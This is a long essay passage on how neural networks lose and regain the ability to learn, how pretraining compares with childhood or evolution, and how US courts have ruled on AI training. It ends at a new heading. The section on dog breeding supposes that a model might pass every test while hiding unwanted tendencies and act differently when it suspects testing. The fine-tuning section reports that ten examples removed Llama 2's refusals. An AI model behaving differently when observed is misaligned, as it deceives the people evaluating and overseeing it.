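Old knowledge can get in the way even when nothing in the new data contradicts it. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a data set until they had learned it, then continued on the whole set. This is a warm start. Other networks trained on the whole set from random weights. Both kinds did equally well on the training pictures, but they differed on pictures they had never seen:

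| Model | Pictures | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (18 layers) | Objects, 10 classes | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet (18 layers) | Objects, 100 classes | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet (18 layers) | House numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | House numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression (one layer) | Objects, 10 classes | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The two halves of the data were random samples from the same collection, so the network learned nothing false from the first half. Yet even a few passes through that half were enough to make it generalise worse. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) builds on the same observation, that a network pretrained on data of the same kind may never generalise as well as a fresh one.

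Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. They seemed to have forgotten the first round of training. This result comes close to supporting the claim, because the networks that learned best had kept the least from that first round.

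However, Ash and Adams also found a method that matches a fresh start and keeps much of what the first round taught. They call it shrink and perturb. Before the second round, it changes each weight as follows:

starting weight = λ × old weight + small random number

With λ at 0.6, a network that received pictures in batches of 1,000 became as accurate as one that restarted from scratch with each batch, and it trained much faster. Shrinking the weights mostly preserves the network's answers. In a simple network with three layers, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or about 0.22. Scores of 6 and 3 for two answers would become about 1.3 and 0.65. The first answer would still be ahead, but its probability would drop from 95 to 66 per cent.

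After shrinking, the network gives the same answers with less confidence. Ash and Adams think this helps because familiar pictures produce an error again. In an ordinary warm start, new pictures change the weights far more than old ones do, and shrinking the weights evens this out. Whatever the exact reason, the better result did not depend on losing the old answers.

Warm starts also often help when new data are scarce. Ash and Adams pretrained a network on one set of images and then trained it on another. Pretraining usually helped when the second set was small but could hurt when it was larger. Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples is normally closer to the small-data case.

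### Networks that stop learning

A single warm start lowers accuracy by a few percentage points. Over hundreds or thousands of tasks, the drop can be much larger, and researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, it concerns how well a network learns new tasks, regardless of how well it remembers old ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated loss of plasticity with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired its 1,000 classes at random, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others before starting the next pair. According to their 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*,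 accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The tasks hadn't become harder, so the network must have become worse at learning them.

In a second experiment, a network learned 100 classes of objects, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Up to 40 classes, the earlier training gave it an advantage over a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes it was 5 per cent less accurate.

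The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the researchers changed the floor's friction every two million steps. A standard method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed every time.

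Inside these networks, many units had become dormant, which means they hardly responded to any input. Others had become nearly identical, and the weights had often grown large. Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which trains as usual but occasionally replaces the units that contribute least. They estimate a unit's contribution with a running average of

size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

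A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 has a score of 0.05. One with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 1 and −0.5 has a score of 3, so the method would replace the first unit before the second. The new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes those outgoing weights. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 classes.

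This forgetting is very selective, since it discards the parts that the network uses least. Dohare and colleagues go further and conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continual source of randomness, but their results are mixed. The ImageNet network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks with a penalty that pulls all weights slightly towards zero, which adds no randomness. The same kind of penalty did not prevent the decline in the experiment with 100 classes. They also say that loss of plasticity is not intrinsic to deep learning, and their remedies are evidence for that.

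In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether this happens to language models. They used eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on five billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded the copy.

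Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the effect was fairly small and began later in larger models. The researchers fitted a formula to the starting point:

number of tasks before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.83

Doubling the size of a model delays the start of the decline by about 77 per cent. The formula predicts that a model with a billion weights will start to decline at 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of pretraining. For seven billion weights, the formula gives nine trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to a model 22 times as large as the largest in the experiment. The three smallest models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of task cannot be the whole cause.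 Dormant units and large weights did not explain the decline either. In the 12-million-weight model, for example, learning kept getting worse even though the share of dormant units had stopped rising.

*FIRE* (2026) tested whether erasing old learning by resetting all the weights helps language models starting a second round of pretraining. A full reset never beat continuing from the existing weights, even when long pretraining had already damaged plasticity, because losing the old knowledge hurt more than restoring the ability to learn helped. The paper's own method, which resets the weights more gently, still worked well after long pretraining.

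### Wiping the network and keeping the records

Full resets have worked better in reinforcement learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 records of its experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those records alone. The robot then trained normally, but it still had not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

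The researchers then tested whether the robot's experience was the problem. They took an agent (a system that learns by acting) that was failing because it had trained too often on each experience, and gave all of its records to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned fast, which showed that the records contained what the old agent needed but that it could no longer learn from them.

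Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of an agent's layers but kept its records of past experience. This raised average scores by 26 per cent on a set of 26 Atari games, and by 31 and 34 per cent for two methods of controlling simulated robots. The researchers compare the agent to Bob, a guitarist who has practised a passage with bad technique and keeps falling back into it after a friend shows him a better one. They suggest that Bob could recover by forgetting his bad habits.

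The comparison leaves out the agent's stored records of past experience. A reset agent recovers within a few thousand steps because it can retrain on these records, and Nikishin and colleagues found that periodically deleting them greatly harmed performance. Bob has no such records, so if he lost his guitar technique, he would have to rebuild it from new practice, helped only by whatever he remembered of his old practice.

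In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with excessive early training on a simpler task to see what went wrong. An agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. During the early training these estimates became far too high, even for situations the agent had experienced. Afterwards the agents could still learn, but often only once the estimates had come down again, so in these cases unlearning did come before new learning.

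Forgetting came before new learning only because the agent's estimates had gone wrong. Hussing and colleagues added a step that rescales the network's internal pattern to length 1 just before the last layer, and the estimates stayed reasonable. With this step, the agent began learning immediately after the same early training. Across 15 tasks, agents using rescaling with 8 updates per experience scored about the same on average as agents using resets with 32. On several tasks with a simulated dog, agents using only resets did no better than random behaviour, while agents using only rescaling did very well.

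Resets still had some value at 32 updates per experience, where agents with both rescaling and resets outperformed, on average, agents with only one of the two. Hussing and colleagues accept that runaway estimates are probably not the only problem, and suggest that agents may also explore too little. Resetting is useful to engineers because it deals with several faults at once without anyone having to identify them, but for the same reason its success is poor evidence about what learning requires.

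### Forgetting on a schedule

In these cases engineers used forgetting to repair a network. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) proposes making forgetting a regular part of training. Its method, forget-and-relearn, alternates between damaging a network and retraining it on the same data. The damage must lower the network's accuracy but leave it above chance, so that some knowledge survives each round.

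The idea is to damage the least useful knowledge most. In one test, the researchers gave a tenth of the training pictures random labels, which a network can only memorise. Resetting some of the weights then hurt accuracy on the mislabelled pictures more than on the others. For their main experiments they reset the later layers of an image classifier, which they expected to hold more of this memorised detail, and kept the early ones. They repeated this ten times and compared the result with ordinary training of the same total length:

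| Pictures | One ordinary run | Ordinary training, same total length | With repeated forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 51.0% | 66.9% | 70.9% |
| Birds | 58.9% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft | 57.2% | 65.3% | 70.8% |
| Dogs | 63.6% | 66.2% | 68.5% |

Forgetting helped in every row, but longer training accounted for more of the improvement over a single run. On flowers, longer training contributed about 16 of the 20 percentage points. An earlier method that resets parts of the network without regard to layer did worse than equally long ordinary training, so it matters what the network forgets. These collections have few pictures per class, which makes the network especially prone to memorising them. On two larger standard collections, forgetting brought no significant gain.

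A further test showed that the benefit arises in the early layers. When the researchers froze the early layers and let only the later ones relearn, the network did not improve. When they reset and froze the later layers (except the output layer) and trained the early ones, it still improved. Repeated forgetting apparently works by making the early layers useful under varied conditions, which improves the knowledge that survives rather than making room for new knowledge.

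Zhou and colleagues point to a parallel in people, the spacing effect. People remember material longer if they spread out their study sessions, and Bjork and Allen showed in 1970 that the effect depends on the material becoming less accessible between sessions. This is a good example of forgetting that helps learning, but it is the weakest kind of forgetting, a temporary difficulty in retrieving material that the student ends up remembering better.

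Language models offer a case closer to the woman who learns Spanish. A model's first layer, the embedding layer, holds a list of numbers for each token of its vocabulary. Quanta Magazine's *How Selective Forgetting Can Help AI Learn Better* reports that Yihong Chen, Mikel Artetxe and colleagues erased this layer again and again while they pretrained a model called RoBERTa. They then retrained it on other languages, with only 5 million tokens instead of the original 70 billion:

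| Test | Standard model | Model with periodic erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| New languages, 125,000 steps of retraining | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| New languages, 5,000 steps of retraining | 37.2 | 57.8 |

The standard model's score of 37.2 is no better than guessing. The erased model did better in the new language, but scored one point lower in the original one. It had the advantage because earlier training had repeatedly erased its vocabulary, so its deeper layers had already adapted to working with a vocabulary learned from scratch, as a new language requires.

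A neuroscientist quoted in the article compares the approach to human memory, which tends to keep the gist of an experience and lose the details. But people don't lose their whole vocabulary at regular intervals, and the woman who learned Spanish kept her French. The experiment shows that erasing can make a network more adaptable, but it gives no reason to think that a learner with room for two vocabularies should give one up.

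### Koch's perceptron

Christian Koch uses a much smaller network to argue that people must unlearn. In *Why Retraining Can Be Harder Than Training* (Koch, 2024), a perceptron with three weights predicts whether customers will buy a mobile phone. It adds up the weights of the features that a phone has and predicts a sale if the total is above zero. Customers in his example wanted cheap phones with keypads in 2000, and touchscreens at any price in 2007:

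| Phone | Sells in 2000 | Sells in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Keypad, cheap | Yes | No |
| Keypad, expensive | No | No |
| Touchscreen, expensive | No | Yes |
| Touchscreen, cheap | No | Yes |

Training on the first column gave weights of −1 for a keypad, −3 for a touchscreen and 2 for a low price. Koch then trained the same perceptron on the second column. It needed three rounds, while a new perceptron with weights of zero needed one.

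His result is easy to check by hand. Go through the phones in order. After each mistake, add 1 to the weights of the phone's features if it should have sold, or subtract 1 if it should not have. Count a total of exactly zero as a mistake. This reproduces the retrained weights that Koch reports:

| Round | Keypad | Touchscreen | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
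| 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

Retraining takes longer here because the old weights are further from a solution than weights of zero are. The touchscreen weight has to rise from −3 to 1, while in a new perceptron it starts from 0. Koch concludes that the network must unlearn its old weights before it can learn new ones, but the table shows no separate stage of unlearning. Each increase in the touchscreen weight weakens the old preference and moves the network toward the new one, and the keypad weight never has to reverse direction.

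If tastes change differently, the old weights can be closer to a solution. Suppose that after 2007 customers still insist on touchscreens but refuse to pay much, so only the cheap touchscreen phone sells. Trained by the same rule, the perceptron with weights of −3, 1 and 1 learns this in three rounds, while a new one needs six. Retraining can therefore be harder or easier than training from scratch, depending on how the new task relates to the old. Koch acknowledges that he tested only one scenario and asks in which cases retraining is harder.

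He nevertheless draws lessons for society from this example, which is too simple to support them, by assuming that human brains work similarly. He suggests that established companies may lose to newcomers because they must first unlearn their traditional views, and that older people may struggle with digital technology because they must first unlearn "analog" concepts. But the perceptron cannot store both sets of preferences because it has no input for the year, whereas a person can easily remember that keypads used to sell well. Adults also never start from zero. Even a young employee at a new phone company brings years of other experience, some of it helpful and some not.

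Experienced people may still find a change harder than beginners do, and one plausible reason is that an old habit competes with the new response. When science contradicted students' intuitions, they answered correctly but slowly, and they still had the intuitions. Koch's advice to be patient and teach the technology also makes sense under this explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to forget how to use a keypad.

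### Critical periods

Age could also matter because animals and people have critical periods, stages of development in which they need certain experience to learn something properly. For example, a child whose cataracts go untreated in infancy may never see well, even if surgeons remove them later. If early learning prevents later learning, this would resemble the problem that warm-started networks have.

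Achille, Rovere and Soatto made the comparison directly. Ash and Adams report that a network in that study, trained on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones, never did as well as one trained on sharp pictures from the start. But Ash and Adams found that a network can also do worse after starting on half of a good dataset, even when those pictures are no different in kind from the later ones. Clear vision in the first years doesn't seem to harm children's later sight, so the resemblance between children and networks may be superficial.

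Language is another common example. People who begin a second language late often find its sounds and grammar difficult, and one explanation is that their first language has become too entrenched. Constantinescu and colleagues looked for a critical period in language models and found none unless they deliberately reduced the models' plasticity. Knowing one language was not enough to prevent those models from learning another. If the same is true of people, a brain that becomes less changeable with age could explain why late learners struggle. Unlearning their first language would then not help, because it would not make the brain more changeable.

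Results from the multilingual models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the larger models, training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, and English helped more than Japanese did. The model with 83 million weights showed no decline until after its seventh cycle, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. Whatever makes a second language harder for teenagers to learn must take effect after far less exposure to language.

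## Which human process training corresponds to

Comparing the 280 billion tokens a model was trained on with a teenager's exposure to language assumes that pretraining corresponds to growing up. On that assumption, the model is a poor learner, because it needs thousands of times more text than a child. Some people instead compare pretraining with evolution, which changes the conclusion. The text then corresponds to the experience of countless ancestors, and the model's own learning begins only when someone types a question.

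### Four mappings

Anyone who draws a conclusion about networks from people has to decide which stage of a network's development to set beside which stage of a person's. Four such mappings are common. Taken literally, they make different predictions about how much data a network should need, what it should forget, and where its values come from (its values being the tendencies that guide its choices, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request):

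| Mapping | Data needed | Forgetting | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as childhood | Tens of millions of words | Later learning leaves most early learning in place | They grow out of examples and upbringing |
| Pretraining as evolution | The experience of countless generations | Abilities can disappear when selection no longer favours them | They can differ from what the process selected for |
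| Fine-tuning as schooling | A modest number of lessons | New subjects leave general knowledge intact | Lessons add rules to an existing character |
| In-context learning as experience | One or a few examples | Important lessons last for years | Experience can change them for good |

People often combine two of these comparisons. Those who compare pretraining to evolution usually treat each conversation as the model's life, while those who compare it to childhood can treat fine-tuning as the schooling that follows.

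### How many words a child hears

By the age of five, children process syntax much as adults do, after hearing about 50 million words, or roughly 27,000 a day. The 50 million estimate appears in a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Current models train on trillions of words, and a single trillion is 20,000 times what a child hears in those five years.

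The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from far less. The call for the latest round, by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, keeps the usual limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. A standard test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues collected these results:

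| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the best entry | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the best entry | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million | 75% |
| Individual adults | – | About 90% |
| Adults, answers combined | – | 96% |

On this test a network comes fairly close to people with a childlike amount of text, but networks do worse on other tests. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on rarer constructions that linguists cite in debates about how children learn grammar, and models of this kind hardly beat chance at forming questions. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP but did worse than both the Llama model and people on GLUE, a set of tasks that test language understanding. Networks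 may therefore need much of the extra text in ordinary pretraining for knowledge and understanding, and much less text for common grammar.

The latest results come from a new track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75 per cent in that track on 6 May. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe the entry that ranked first when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They used a larger model that processes text character by character, and had another language model summarise and translate the English training text. This is useful engineering, but it weakens the comparison with children, because the model that wrote the summaries was presumably trained on vastly more text than any child encounters. Some of what it learned could reach the new model through the summaries.

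The word limits are also more generous than they look. Since 2025 the rules have let a model go through its text about ten times, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, or 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. The organisers originally justified repetition by saying that people revisit their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. The theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus repeatedly revives memories, offers some, but a revived memory of a conversation is rarely word for word.

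If pretraining closely resembled childhood, training on the kind of language children hear should also help. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from transcripts of conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Training on simple sentences first, as children tend to hear them, brought no consistent gain either. Bazin and colleagues infer that infants and language models learn by different computations. They may be right, but BLiMP could also be too insensitive to show the benefit, since even ten times more text raises the best score by only five points.

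### Sight, action and inheritance

Counting only words leaves out most of what a child takes in. If she is awake for 12 hours a day and sees one new picture every second, she will have seen 79 million pictures by the age of five. If each picture counts as 300 to 1,000 tokens, they add between 24 and 79 billion tokens to her 50 million words. A model trained on a trillion tokens would then have had roughly 13 to 42 times as much data as the child, instead of thousands of times as much.

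In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern finds this way of closing the gap unconvincing. He argues that most of what we see is predictable, so a second picture of the same room adds very little to the first. He also points out that deaf people and blind people often have normal general reasoning ability, which would be impossible if so much depended on the quantity of sensory input. This is good evidence against the importance of any one sense, but it doesn't show that all the senses together contribute little, because a blind child still hears, touches and explores.

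Children also choose what to learn about. A child who asks "What's that?" gets information where she lacks it, while a language model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. In principle, choosing could greatly reduce the data needed. Gwern doubts that it does in practice, because children often choose badly and will watch the same video hundreds of times. On the value of having a body, he says that training on robotics data has so far done nothing for other abilities. The BabyLM Challenge has not settled the value of sight, either. The only entry in its 2025 track for text and images did worse than the organisers' own models, though Charpentier and colleagues accept that the supplied images may have held entrants back. The 2026 rules dropped the separate track.

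What a child inherits is harder to measure. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are compatible with countless grammars, so she must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Several researchers argue that language models refute this, because they learn grammar without built-in rules of language. Bazin and colleagues reply that a refutation would need a model that reaches human level when trained on only as much text as a child's exposure to language, and no BabyLM entry does so consistently. They add that the failures so far don't prove Chomsky right, because a better design might still succeed.

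A fair test would give a network the prior knowledge that people bring to a task, or take that knowledge away from the people. Gwern argues that in narrow comparisons like this, networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. In one, experimenters raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a transformer's. If he is right, networks may need so much pretraining text because they have to learn so much from scratch, rather than because they learn little from each example.

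Networks and people also forget differently. Networks can abruptly lose an old skill, which people seldom do, but Gwern notes that GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once, whereas most adults have lost nearly all their memories of early childhood. Some of those memories still have indirect effects. For instance, people may recognise a blurred picture faster if they saw it in early childhood, which suggests that the memories are suppressed more than erased. Comparing pretraining to childhood therefore leads people to underestimate how much a network can retain from a single reading and overestimate how well its skills survive further training.

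### Pretraining as evolution

*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, an online essay, compares the whole of pretraining to evolution, the weights to DNA, and what the model has picked up since the conversation began to what a person knows. Children learn language from much less data than ChatGPT, the essay argues, because evolution has already shaped their brains. On this view, ChatGPT knows about Abraham Lincoln the way a child knows to pull her hand away from a hot oven, and only what a user tells it counts as knowledge in the human sense.

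A commenter objected that the genome is too small for this role. Each DNA base is one of four letters, which is two bits, so 3 billion bases hold at most 750 megabytes. Gwern cites a very loose estimate of 100 trillion connections in the brain. Even at one bit per connection, storing them would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. The commenter concluded that about 99.9 per cent of what people know must come from their own lives. Pretraining has no such bottleneck, because everything the model learns from it is stored in the weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several hundred times the size of the genome.

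The author answered that a short program can produce very complicated behaviour, and that the brain probably uses many connections to store little information. These replies make the 99.9 per cent figure doubtful, but the comparison still fails for facts. However well evolution compresses what it passes on, genes could not give a newborn the knowledge that Lincoln was president or that Astana is a capital, and pretraining puts this kind of fact into a model's weights.

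The author later withdrew most of the essay and added a list of its mistakes. The author had inherited the belief that a child's surroundings contain too little data, and had no compelling reasons for it. Children get a huge amount of information besides language. The author had mentioned this as an afterthought but now saw it as a strong objection to the rest of the essay. The author had also confused how strongly evolution shapes learning with how much detail it supplies. A reflex such as pulling back from heat is hard to override but takes little information to specify. The author still found comparisons with people useful, but mainly for noticing the differences.

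Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the same mapping because it explains several differences. Human learning has no separate training phase, but human intelligence has two phases if we count evolution as the first. Pretraining needs enormous amounts of data, as evolution did, while a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, as a person can. Buckman also says that evolution can forget catastrophically. He gives no example, but a reader supplied one, our ancestors' loss of the ability to breathe underwater, though that took far longer than fifteen rounds of practice.

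He adds that, under some assumptions, evolution is a form of gradient descent. Suppose half the animals in a population have a value of −0.1 for some trait and half have 0.1, and that the first group leaves 0.95 times the average number of offspring and the second 1.05 times. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the average value rises from 0 to 0.005 in one generation. This is the variance of the trait (0.01) times the slope of reproductive success (0.5), so the variance acts as the learning rate. Backpropagation calculates its slopes, which is far faster than waiting for births and deaths. But the mathematics doesn't settle whether training corresponds to evolution or childhood, because the Rescorla–Wagner rule for learning within one animal's life is gradient descent too.

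Buckman concedes that language models have more weights than people have DNA, and that a model at the start of a conversation is much more capable than a newborn. Another commenter on the earlier essay avoided both problems by comparing evolution to researchers improving their designs, DNA to the training program, and a person's development to training itself. This mapping again treats pretraining as childhood, but accounts better for the evolution and DNA that come before it.

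### Experience that ends with the conversation

The strongest evidence for treating in-context learning as a person's experience is that pretraining must first create the ability to learn in context. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test entries by putting instructions in the input, but found that models trained on the challenge's small datasets couldn't reliably learn that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier match to the current text and copy what came next, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is dozens of times what a five-year-old has heard. A child can learn from experience without such preparation, presumably because evolution has already done it.

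The mapping between in-context learning and human learning from experience fails on how long the learning lasts. A person can remember a news report the next day, while a model has lost it by the next conversation. For this reason, and because the input holds so little compared with the weights, the commenter who raised the genome objection thought in-context learning was closer to short-term memory. It seems to be as fast as learning from experience but as short-lived as the memory of a telephone number. This also applies to values. A user may argue a model into a different attitude, but the next user meets the original one, whereas a person who has changed her mind about eating meat usually still holds the new view the next day.

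### Sudden progress and dogs

Comparing training to evolution also matters for forecasts. Human abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very fast. Some people expect AI to make a similar jump, which they call the sharp left turn, and expect its safety measures to fail when it does. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks.

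Animals pass on their genes, but most of what they learn dies with them. People began to pass on some of their learning through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. This jump came from preserving learning that had previously been lost with each generation. AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, because they put most of their computation into one long training run and keep the result. Pope still thinks rapid progress is possible, for example if AI systems speed up AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt and easier to test along the way.

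Defenders of the comparison can reply using the mapping Pope was attacking. If a conversation corresponds to a life, AI has millions of learners that vanish along with what they have learned. A method that carried those lessons into later conversations would do for models roughly what culture did for people. How big a jump this would cause depends on how much models learn in conversations compared with training, and Pope's figures cover only brains and genes. His argument also requires that culture, rather than some change in the brain, caused the human jump. Gwern's remark that the human brain increasingly looks like a scaled-up primate brain supports this but doesn't prove it.

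In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to warn that an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. Pope rejects this use of evolution as well.

A 2026 proposal keeps the idea of selection but compares training with selective breeding. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies and what they must be good at, much as developers choose the training text and what to reward, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which people evolved. Breeding made dogs reasonably well disposed towards people. The proposal includes the caveat that breeding is still much cruder than gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in response to examples instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Training is more like learning in a brain in this respect. But developers can choose the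 reward, while parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, and bullying or cheating can feel good to a child.

Breeding is therefore the better analogy for who sets the target of training, and human learning is the better analogy for how the learner changes. Neither helps us determine whether training has reached its target. A breeder selects for behaviour she can see, and a model that behaves well in every test may only be suppressing what its developers wanted to remove. The friendliness of dogs is weak evidence about whether this has happened, since nobody expects a dog to behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, as a model might.

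### Schools and squirrels

Fine-tuning looks like schooling because it is short, comes after most of the learning, and often uses questions with sample answers. The comparison is roughly right about the amount of data, since a few thousand examples can teach a pretrained model a new task. It is less accurate about forgetting, because lessons in geography don't normally ruin a pupil's arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning on one subject damaged unrelated abilities in the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested. It is least reliable for values, since ten examples were enough to stop Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests, and it is hard to imagine ten lessons changing a pupil so much. Pupils also learn from explanations that they can question, which is more like putting a rule in a model's input than changing its weights.

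Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that learning from correct answers is a poor model of how animals learn. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he said on a podcast in September 2025. He pointed out that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school, and that only humans have schools. If he is right, the comparison between pretraining and childhood is also doubtful, because next-token prediction trains on correct answers too.

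The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, agrees that nature doesn't hand out labelled examples. His reply is that a learner can often get the labels from somewhere else. For a language model the next word in the text is the label. An image generator can learn by adding a known amount of noise to a picture and predicting what it added. Chess is harder, because the only feedback is a win or a loss after many moves. A method called temporal-difference learning turns this into a prediction problem by training the program to estimate how promising each position is:

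new value = old value + learning rate × (value of next position − old value)

If a position has a value of 0.50, the next one has 0.70 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first value rises to 0.52. At the end of the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the next value. This is the same kind of error correction as the delta rule, except that the program supplies most of the targets itself.

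Rothschild acknowledges that almost any learning problem fits this description in some trivial sense. He finds it significant that so many problems, though not all, can be recast in a form that networks can solve. Even with plenty of data, he says, today's networks do not work out Newton's laws from watching objects move. He offers two possible counterparts in animals. The brain may constantly predict what it will sense next and learn from its mistakes. Dopamine neurons track errors in expected reward much as the chess program does, a parallel that Sutton has helped to document.

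This is a good reply to the claim that animals can't learn from right answers because nobody gives them any. A squirrel that expects a branch to hold and then falls has its prediction corrected without a teacher. But Rothschild makes his argument conditional on AI being a useful model of human learning, and he doesn't try to prove that it is. His description is also too general to help us choose between the mappings' predictions. It fits a rat learning about a tone, a child listening to her parents and a language model in pretraining, even though they differ enormously in how much data they need and how they forget.

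### Readers in court

In June 2025, Judge Alsup relied on the comparison with human learners in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, while Judge Chhabria objected in *Kadrey v. Meta* that it ignores how many competing works a model can produce. Both judges still found that the training was fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission.

Alsup's comparison depends on treating pretraining as a kind of reading. If pretraining is more like evolution, there is no reader until the process has produced one, so a writer's freedom to learn from books is no longer an obvious precedent. Chhabria's objection would apply under either comparison, because it concerns what people can do with the finished model.

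Even Alsup applied the comparison to only part of what Anthropic had done. He found that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, just as learning from a stolen book doesn't excuse the theft. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and that the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Chhabria's ruling for Meta applies to only thirteen authors, and he warned that flooding the market with AI-written works could defeat fair use in a case with better evidence.

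The first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, and went against the AI company. ROSS had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, editors' summaries of points of law, to train a search tool that competed with Westlaw. The Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, because the tool served much the same purpose as the headnotes and threatened their market. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court also noted that ROSS could have trained on the judicial opinions themselves, which are free, but chose the headnotes because it was easier. These points would have changed little if the tool had learned the way a law student does.

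The three rulings also differ on payment. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the Third Circuit counted harm to a possible market for licensing headnotes as training data. Alsup had held that authors have no right to such a market, and Chhabria had dismissed the argument for one as circular, because a company owes a fee for training only if the training isn't fair use.

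The appeals court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because it could only return existing passages. The ruling therefore leaves open whether companies may train chatbots on copyrighted books, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* points out. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use, and The Rio Times had found no decision by 5 November. The US Justice Department had filed a statement in the same litigation on 1 September, relying on *Bartz* to argue that training is transformative, so Alsup's comparison of a model to an aspiring writer may soon come up in court again.

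## When similar behaviour shows a similar mechanism

Judge Alsup could compare a model to an aspiring writer because both take in books and then produce new text. Their behaviour is similar, but two systems can behave alike and work in quite different ways. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether a network that behaves like a human learner also works like one, starting with young children's use of verbs.

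### From "went" to "goed" and back

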